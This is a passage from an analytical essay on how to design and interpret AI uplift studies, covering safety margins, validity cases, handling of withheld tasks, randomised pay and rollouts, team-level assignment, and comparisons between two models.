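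Margins also run out. Measured uplift on the bioweapons plans rose from 1.53x with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 2.53x with Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released three months later. That is a factor of 1.65, as large as Sonnet 4's entire room for error. A developer who carried a result over to the next model could lose the whole margin in one release. (Anthropic did reuse Opus 4's result in its discussion of Opus 4.6, but that model already had the stricter protections.)

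A margin is therefore large enough if the decision would stay the same with every uncertain quantity at the bad end of its plausible range, and if the developer has tested the strongest users and tools it can find and will retest before better tools or models can close the gap. A model that adds almost nothing, even for experts with the best available agent, would meet this standard. None of the three cases in the table meets it on the measured figure alone.

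### A validity case for uplift evidence

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes that institutions write a "validity case" before relying on an AI system's claims about people, for instance in hiring or healthcare. The paper doesn't discuss uplift trials, but its requirements fit them well. The institution has to define its claim, show that it is interpreting its measurements correctly, and explain why the evidence applies to the intended people and setting. It also has to list the changes that would require a new assessment and name someone who can suspend use.

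Mukundan and colleagues point out that a successful randomised trial supports a claim about one intervention, one outcome and one setting, and that extending the claim requires further evidence. They describe four findings an assessor might reach and how to respond to each. The examples in the last column apply these findings to uplift.

| Finding | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no clear meaning | Reformulate or withdraw it | A survey question that staff interpret as referring to different thresholds |
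| The claim is clear but the evidence is too weak | Get better evidence, narrow the use or don't rely on it | Anthropic's 16-person survey as proof of very low risk |
| The evidence supports a limited use | Allow only that use, and monitor it | Hong and colleagues' trial as evidence about average novices with mid-2025 models |
| The evidence contradicts the claim, or a key assumption fails | Suspend reliance and investigate | RAND's cybersecurity trial after an agent solved every challenge |

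An ordinary safety case could include all of this. The proposal's main addition is a required decision about each weakness. Mukundan and colleagues warn against averaging strong and weak evidence into a single score, because the average can hide a serious gap. A carefully randomised trial with hundreds of participants would still fail if it left out the most dangerous route.

They also recommend independent assessment where an institution's incentives could undermine its own review, as when an AI company decides whether to release a product. METR's reviews partly meet this recommendation. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the May review, though it removed nothing from it. METR says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from the November assessment had several plausible interpretations, so outside experts who saw it might have reached different conclusions.

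## Study designs that make results easier to transfer

Many of the people who run uplift studies have faced these problems themselves. Paskov and colleagues, a team led from RAND, approached 53 of them in July and August 2025 and interviewed the 16 who agreed. Fourteen of the 16 were based in the United States, and 13 worked at universities or independent research institutions. Two team members separately reviewed each transcript for recurring themes. The sample is too small and too concentrated in the United States to show how often a problem occurs, but it includes experience that is rarely published. The interviewees did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies they discussed, for commercial or security reasons.

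### What practitioners find difficult

Cost often determines whom a study recruits. One interviewee wanted to study how AI affects practising lawyers but recruited law students because lawyers' time was too expensive. Some teams handpick participants who are likely to finish, which makes the data more consistent but the sample less typical.

Participants also differ in how well they use AI. The interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift for a complete novice because they wouldn't know how to use the tool. After six months of learning, the same person might succeed at the same task.

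Some studies allow the control group only a basic internet search, while others provide specialist software or a human expert to consult, so a 20% uplift in one study may mean something quite different in another. It is also hard to keep the control group from using AI, since anyone can open a chatbot, whereas the control group in a drug trial probably can't get hold of the drug.

The people in the control group may be changing too. *Cyborg evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that engineers who have come to depend on AI are slower without it than engineers used to be. Suppose a task took an engineer 8 hours by hand in 2024, takes the same engineer 20 hours by hand today, and takes 4 hours with AI. The uplift over the engineer's unassisted speed today is 5x, which is the figure a company needs when planning for an AI outage. An economist comparing output with 2024 needs the uplift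 over the engineer's unassisted speed that year, which is only 2x.

Most trials measure how well people use AI now, but a safety decision usually depends on how well they will use it after a few years of practice. Testing the same people again six months later doesn't show how much they improved through practice, because the models will have changed too. If the developer keeps the old model available, researchers can retest people on it, and any improvement then comes from the users and the tools around the model. But developers don't always keep old models available. While preparing, one team found that a model had started refusing more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available.

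### Guidelines for AI trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines based on five principles. Researchers should measure the ability they claim to measure, show that AI caused any difference they find, state whom the result applies to, use adequate statistics, and let others check their work. A perfectly randomised trial with a poor outcome measure gives, in the paper's words, "a credible answer to the wrong question", so strength on one principle doesn't make up for weakness on another.

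The paper also provides a template for stating results, with blanks for the population, task, kind of AI access, effect size and interval, outcome, comparison and period. METR's first developer trial fits the template well. Among 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects between February and June 2025, permission to use AI increased task time by 19% (2% to 39%) compared with a ban on generative AI. The claim "AI slows programmers down" omits most of these details, and applying the result to other developers, projects or tools requires further evidence.

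Some of the guidelines are demanding. For new claims about AI's effects, the paper recommends a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, which requires about 70% more participants for the same chance of detecting an effect. METR's finding of a slowdown would not meet this threshold, because its confidence interval only just excludes zero. The paper also acknowledges that no one has yet tested whether following the guidelines leads to better studies.

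### Naming the target population and recording who is missing

Stating the target population before recruitment takes almost no effort. It makes the team decide whether, for example, law students can stand in for practicing lawyers, and it stops anyone from choosing a flattering population once the results are in. If the target population can't be recruited, as with attackers, the team has to explain why its stand-ins should gain as much from AI. Stating the population doesn't change who volunteers, so the researchers also need to know who from that population didn't take part.

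Results are easier to transfer when a study records which people and tasks were left out. Researchers can keep a list of everyone invited, noting whether they agreed to take part, why, and how much they use AI. They can also list all the work each developer has planned, with forecast times, before the developer chooses which tasks to submit. METR found that 30% to 50% of the developers it surveyed had withheld tasks, but this doesn't show what share of tasks was missing. If 40% of developers each withheld a quarter of their tasks, 10% of all tasks would be missing. If they each withheld three quarters, 30% would be missing.

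Such records take participants' time, and some people who refuse a trial will refuse a questionnaire too. Developers could also leave a task off the list if they suspect that listing it will mean doing it by hand. For open-source projects, researchers can partly avoid this by making the list themselves from the project's public record of bugs and requests.

### Bounds for missing cases

Once researchers know what share of the cases is missing, they can calculate a range for the overall gain without guessing what the missing cases were like. Let m be the missing share, g the average saving on the recorded tasks, and L and H the lowest and highest average savings that the missing tasks could plausibly have. The overall saving then lies between

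(1 − m)g + mL and (1 − m)g + mH.

Suppose AI saves 4% of the time, about what METR found among its new recruits, on the 70% of tasks recorded in a trial, and could save between 0 and 90% on the 30% that were withheld. The recorded tasks contribute 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 percentage points to the overall saving, and the withheld tasks contribute between 0 and 0.3 × 90 = 27 points. The overall saving is therefore between 2.8% and 29.8%.

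The range is 27 points wide however many tasks the trial records, because its width depends only on the share of tasks that are missing and how little is known about them. A few variations on the example show that the assumptions matter a great deal.

| Assumption | Lowest saving | Highest saving |
|---|---|---|
| 30% withheld, with savings of 0 to 90% | 2.8% | 29.8% |
| AI might also make the withheld tasks take up to 20% longer | −3.2% | 29.8% |
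| AI helps at least as much on withheld tasks as on recorded ones | 4.0% | 29.8% |
| Only 10% withheld, with savings of 0 to 90% | 3.6% | 12.6% |
| 30% withheld, and the 4% could be anything from −9% to 15% | −6.3% | 37.5% |

The last row also accounts for chance, using the confidence interval for METR's new recruits. Because that interval is so wide, the trial would need both more data on the recorded tasks and fewer withheld tasks.

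These figures weight every task equally. If the withheld tasks take three times as long by hand as the others, they make up 56% of the hours, and the saving in hours could be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. Even rough forecasts from developers of how long each withheld task would take are therefore worth collecting.

A wide range can still be enough to decide on. The first row of the table is enough for a company that would buy the tool for a 2% saving, but a company that needs 10% can't tell whether it would get it. A safety case depends on the upper end, so the same range could be enough to block a release.

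The cheapest way to narrow the range may be to collect data on a few of the missing cases. If developers have withheld 100 tasks, researchers could pick 20 at random, pay well for them, and toss a coin to decide which ones allow AI. With only 20 tasks the estimate would be noisy, but it would come from the withheld tasks themselves and replace an assumption that ranged from 0 to 90%.

### Sampling by AI skill, or training it

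To deal with differences in AI skill, the practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested testing for skill during recruitment, randomising separately among skilled and unskilled users, training everyone, or adjusting for skill afterwards. A study that recruits enough users at each skill level can estimate the gain for each group separately. Anyone who knows the mix of skills in another workplace can then reweight those estimates to fit it.

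Comparing two groups' gains requires a much larger sample than measuring the average gain, because each group contains only half of the participants and the errors in the two estimates add up. Detecting a difference as large as the average gain takes four times as many people. The median study in the interviews had 110 participants, so if that was only just enough to detect its average effect, it would have needed 440 to detect a difference of the same size. Skill is also difficult to measure. Years of use and self-ratings are easy to collect, but one developer in METR's first trial misreported their experience by more than 50 hours.

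Training participants is simpler, but the results then provide little evidence of how untrained staff would do now. An afternoon's course is also a poor substitute for years of practice. Hong and colleagues gave laboratory novices four hours of training in AI use, and many still never uploaded a photograph of their work.

Researchers could instead assign a training course at random, separately from access to AI. Half the people with AI and half of those without it would take the course, and comparing the AI gain with and without training would show what the course adds. If training brings ordinary users' gains up to those of early adopters, practice probably set the early adopters apart, and their results are a reasonable guide to the future. If ordinary users barely improve, the early adopters' gains may come from their jobs or employers, or the course may have been too short. Such a trial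 needs four groups instead of two, and the same shortage of participants makes the gains hard to compare.

### Paying people to work without AI

METR couldn't tell how much its pay cut had contributed to the refusals in its second trial. Offering developers randomly chosen pay rates would separate the effect of pay from that of their growing reluctance to work without AI. It would also show how the gain from AI varies with that reluctance.

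Suppose a researcher invites 300 developers, randomly offering a third of them each of three hourly rates, and gets these results:

| Hourly pay | Number who join, out of 100 | Average time saving among them | Saving among those who need at least this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 30 | 5% | 5% |
| $100 | 50 | 9% | 15% |
| $150 | 70 | 13% | 23% |

Because the rates are assigned at random, the three groups of 100 are alike apart from chance. The 50 people who accept $100 therefore include about 30 who would have accepted $50 and would save 5% on average. For all 50 to average 9%, the other 20 must average (50 × 9 − 30 × 5) / 20 = 15%. The same calculation gives 23% for those who would accept $150 but not $100.

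A trial that paid everyone $50 would have measured savings of 5%. This design shows that savings rise with people's reluctance to give up AI. If the 30 people who refuse to give it up even for $150 save at least 23%, the average over all 100 is at least 16%. The design traces part of the marginal treatment effect curve, with people ordered by how much they dislike working without AI.

The calculation assumes that pay affects who joins but not how they work. That could be wrong if higher pay makes developers take more care or feel obliged to submit tasks they would otherwise have withheld. Each figure in the last column also comes from subtracting one noisy average from another, so it is much less certain than the figure beside it.

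If each participant worked 40 hours, this design would cost $680,000 in pay, compared with $180,000 for offering the same 300 people $50 an hour. Open-source developers also talk to each other, so participants may learn that a colleague earns three times as much for the same work and resent it.

### Rollouts in random order

A company that can't give everyone a new tool at once can choose at random who gets it first. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that researchers underuse this opportunity, which adds little to the cost because the company was going to stagger access anyway. The study covers the company's actual staff, including those who would never answer a recruitment email.

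A long enough staggered rollout can also show how results change as people gain practice. Suppose a company randomly divides its staff into four groups and gives the tool to one more group every three months. Eight months after the rollout begins, the first group has had the tool for eight months and the third for two, and both are using the same version. The difference in their output shows the effect of six more months of practice. The fourth group, which doesn't have the tool yet, shows what staff would produce without it.

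The waiting period is also the main drawback, since managers who believe in a tool are reluctant to hold it back for nine months. The electronics manufacturer in the study by Cui and colleagues randomised the order, but its six-week rollout was too short to give a precise estimate. Staff who are waiting may also open private accounts, which more of them can do now than in 2022. Randomising the order lets researchers estimate the effect at one company, which may still not be typical.

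### Randomising whole teams

Randomly assigning individuals to work with or without AI works badly when colleagues affect one another. An employee with an assistant may share prompts with a colleague who doesn't have one, or give that colleague much more code to review. The difference between their results then no longer isolates the effect of AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends assigning whole groups where such spillovers are likely, so that people who work together are all in the same condition.

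Assigning a tool to whole teams can also detect gains that require people to change their habits together. If whole teams had received licences in the Copilot experiment at 66 firms, they could have agreed to replace some meetings with summaries, and the experiment would have shown whether they did.

The drawback is that ten people on one team tell researchers less than ten people on ten teams, because teammates share a manager, a codebase and a workload. Let s be the number of people in each team and ρ the share of the variation in output that comes from differences between teams. Compared with assigning individuals, a trial needs more participants by a factor of

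1 + (s − 1)ρ.

With teams of 10 and ρ of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so 1,000 employees provide about as much information as 526 assigned individually. With departments of 50, the factor is 5.9 and the equivalent number falls to about 170. Studies that assign small teams need fewer employees for the same precision, but more of a small team's work crosses into other teams, which reintroduces spillovers.

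### Going to less willing sites

None of these designs helps if every firm that hosts a study is enthusiastic about AI. Choosing sites at random would help, as Allcott's energy data suggest, but firms can refuse to take part. Researchers can pay them to participate, just as they can pay reluctant developers.

Suppose a researcher draws 40 firms at random and asks them to host a trial. Ten agree without payment, and another 15 agree when offered a fee. If the first ten gain an average of 12% and the other 15 gain 4%, the average for all 25 is 7.2%. The lower gain in the paid group also gives the researcher a reason to expect small gains at the 15 firms that refused. If both groups gain about the same, willingness to host probably matters less than it did for the energy letters. In either case, the researcher still needs to put bounds on the gains at the firms that refused.

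A manager who hosts a trial only for the fee may never mention the tool to staff, which would keep take-up low. The result would then be a poor measure of how much the tool can help the people who use it, though still a fair forecast for equally indifferent employers. Each paid site could also be far more expensive than a volunteer site, because of the fee and the work of supporting staff who didn't ask for a trial.

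Repeating a study is useful even when the first result looks clear, because how well a result transfers depends on how much effects vary between settings, and a single trial can't measure that. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalyses METR's early-2025 trial, allowing for the possibility that AI's true effect varies a lot between studies. The average effect remained a slowdown of 10% to 20%, but the probability of a slowdown was only 66% to 79%. On that analysis, a second study could have found a large speedup with the same tools.

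### Comparing two models on one task

In a pilot published in November 2026, METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time for the same task of making a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing AI model further training) run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

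Because both groups had AI and METR chose the task, the pilot removed the main reasons for refusing to join or withholding tasks. Counting only active human time also avoids the earlier trial's confusion over what to record while an agent runs by itself. In principle, researchers could also limit the effect of participants' expectations by hiding the model's name behind a common interface, which is impossible when one group has no AI.

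In return, METR gave up estimating how much AI helps compared with no AI. If Opus 4.6 makes people 1.1 times as fast on this task as they are unaided, Fable 5 makes them about 2 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 doubles their speed, Fable 5 makes them 3.6 times as fast. Researchers could chain such comparisons back to an older model that people have tested against no AI. But the errors would multiply, so if three links were each 10% too high, the total would be 33% too high.

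The pilot is also limited because it tested only one task. Making a script run faster suits AI well, because running the script shows immediately whether a change has worked. If a researcher spends 30% of the week on such work, and the newer model is no better for the other 70%, the whole job goes only 1.15 times as fast. The speed-up could also have been different after two hours or twenty, since one group may make the easy improvements sooner and then get stuck.

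More tasks would help. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a standing set of perhaps 50 tasks, averaging one hour each with AI, to be timed with each new model. It estimates that one engineer per task would cost about $10,000 per model, and that specialists in a field such as AI research would cost up to ten times as much. The times without AI would be estimates. For example, the post assumes that a small JavaScript interpreter would take 80 hours. Any error in that figure would distort the measured uplift, but it would cancel out when comparing two models on the same tasks.

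A fixed task still can't show whether a better model changes ordinary work. Hua (2026) studied this question in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off all access to Fable 5 for 19 days, so its users had to switch models. Hua used public GitHub code to compare 297 of these users with 8,908 developers who had stayed on Claude Opus 4.8. Access to Fable 5 was estimated to raise the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

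Hua's result is compatible with METR's 1.8x. Opus 4.8 is newer than the model in METR's comparison, and the outcome left little room for improvement because developers were already merging over 90% of their pull requests. In a sample that Hua checked, 95% of merges were made by the person who wrote the change, usually without anyone else's approval. Such a merge shows that the developer was satisfied, but not how long the work took or what it was worth. A company could come closer to combining the real work in Hua's study with the sensitive measure in METR's pilot, which used one artificial task. It could randomly assign its own developers to an older or a newer model for their normal work, record their active time, and have reviewers grade the results without knowing which model produced them.
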